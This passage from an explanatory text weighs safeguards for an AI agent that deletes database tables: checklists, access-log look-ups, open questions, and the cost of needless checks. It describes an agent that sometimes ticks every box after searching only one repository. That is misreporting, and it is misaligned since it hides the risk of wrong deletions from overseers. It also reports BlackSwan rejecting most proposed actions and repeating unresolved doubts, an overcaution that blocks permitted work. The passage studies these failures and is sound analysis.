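| It never considered a monthly job | Sometimes, if the model knows that companies run such jobs | Yes, if it really searches the scheduler | Yes, since the job ran within the past 40 days |
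| It considered other readers and went ahead | Rarely, since it already knew about the gap | Yes, if it obeys the last line | Yes |
| It saw the job in a long list forty steps earlier | Perhaps, if it looks back through its context | Yes, because it searches the scheduler again | Yes |
| A spreadsheet on someone's laptop reads the table once a year | Rarely | No, because nothing on the list covers it | Only if the log goes back a year |

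The open question takes almost no effort to ask and, unlike the checklist, could bring up a kind of reader the company did not plan for. But it can't establish whether that reader exists, so it is useful only if it leads to a search, as the suspicions do in BlackSwan.

The checklist depends on the agent doing what it reports. Take the earlier figures, in which 30% of tables that look unused have a reader, a thorough search finds 90% of readers, and a search of one repository finds 20%. After a thorough search finds nothing, the chance of a reader is about 4%. Now suppose that one time in five the agent ticks every box after searching only the one repository. Its searches then find an average of

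0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%

of readers, and the chance that a table with every box ticked has a reader rises to about 9%. That is above the 5% at which deleting stops being worth the risk. Asking the agent to quote its search results would make it easier for a program to notice that a search never took place.

The required look-up does not depend on the agent's diligence or on anyone having thought of invoices, because the log records every reader. But if the log covers only two weeks, the company could easily miss a job that runs on the first of the month, and the clean result might make the agent more confident than before.

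The safeguards can also be combined, with the look-up running before every deletion and the open question kept for deletions that would be hard to undo.

### The cost of needless checks

A safeguard that catches more errors usually interrupts more good work as well. Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 notes, of which 100 leave out a fact. At the rates Fox and colleagues measured on their constructed notes, the step-by-step method would flag about 25 of the 100 and 24 of the other 900. The single prompt would flag about 37 of the 100 and 56 of the 900. If the step-by-step method also flagged notes that lacked a less important fact, it would find 59 of the 100, but a physician would also have to review 321 notes needlessly.

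Checks also take computing time. On three of the four models tested, BlackSwan completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks as a plain agent, at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. It rejected 54% of the actions that agents proposed, compared with 8% for ACCORD. When an instruction was ambiguous, it could raise the same doubt repeatedly without resolving it. Oh and colleagues suggest that the agent ask the user when a doubt keeps coming back.

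Asking people also has a downside, and five of the six models on ClosureBench asked too readily when the record justified a refusal. Suppose a company deletes 1,000 tables a year. 900 are temporary tables, each with a 1% chance of having a reader. The other 100 are like the table in the example, each with a 26% chance of having a reader after a search of one repository. A wrong deletion is still 20 times as bad as asking the person who manages the data, who always knows the answer.

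| Policy | Questions asked | Wrong deletions | Total cost, in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 35 | 700 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Ask only about the 100 riskier tables | 100 | 9 | 280 |

Always asking before deleting a table is worse than never asking, even though it prevents every mistake. It could be even worse in practice, because someone who gets 1,000 questions, nearly all about unused tables, may start approving deletions without looking.

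If an automatic look-up in the access log takes a twentieth as much effort as asking a question and identifies the same readers, checking the log before all 1,000 deletions takes only as much effort as asking 50 questions. The company should therefore check every table. Where the log is incomplete, the agent would still need to ask about the riskier tables.
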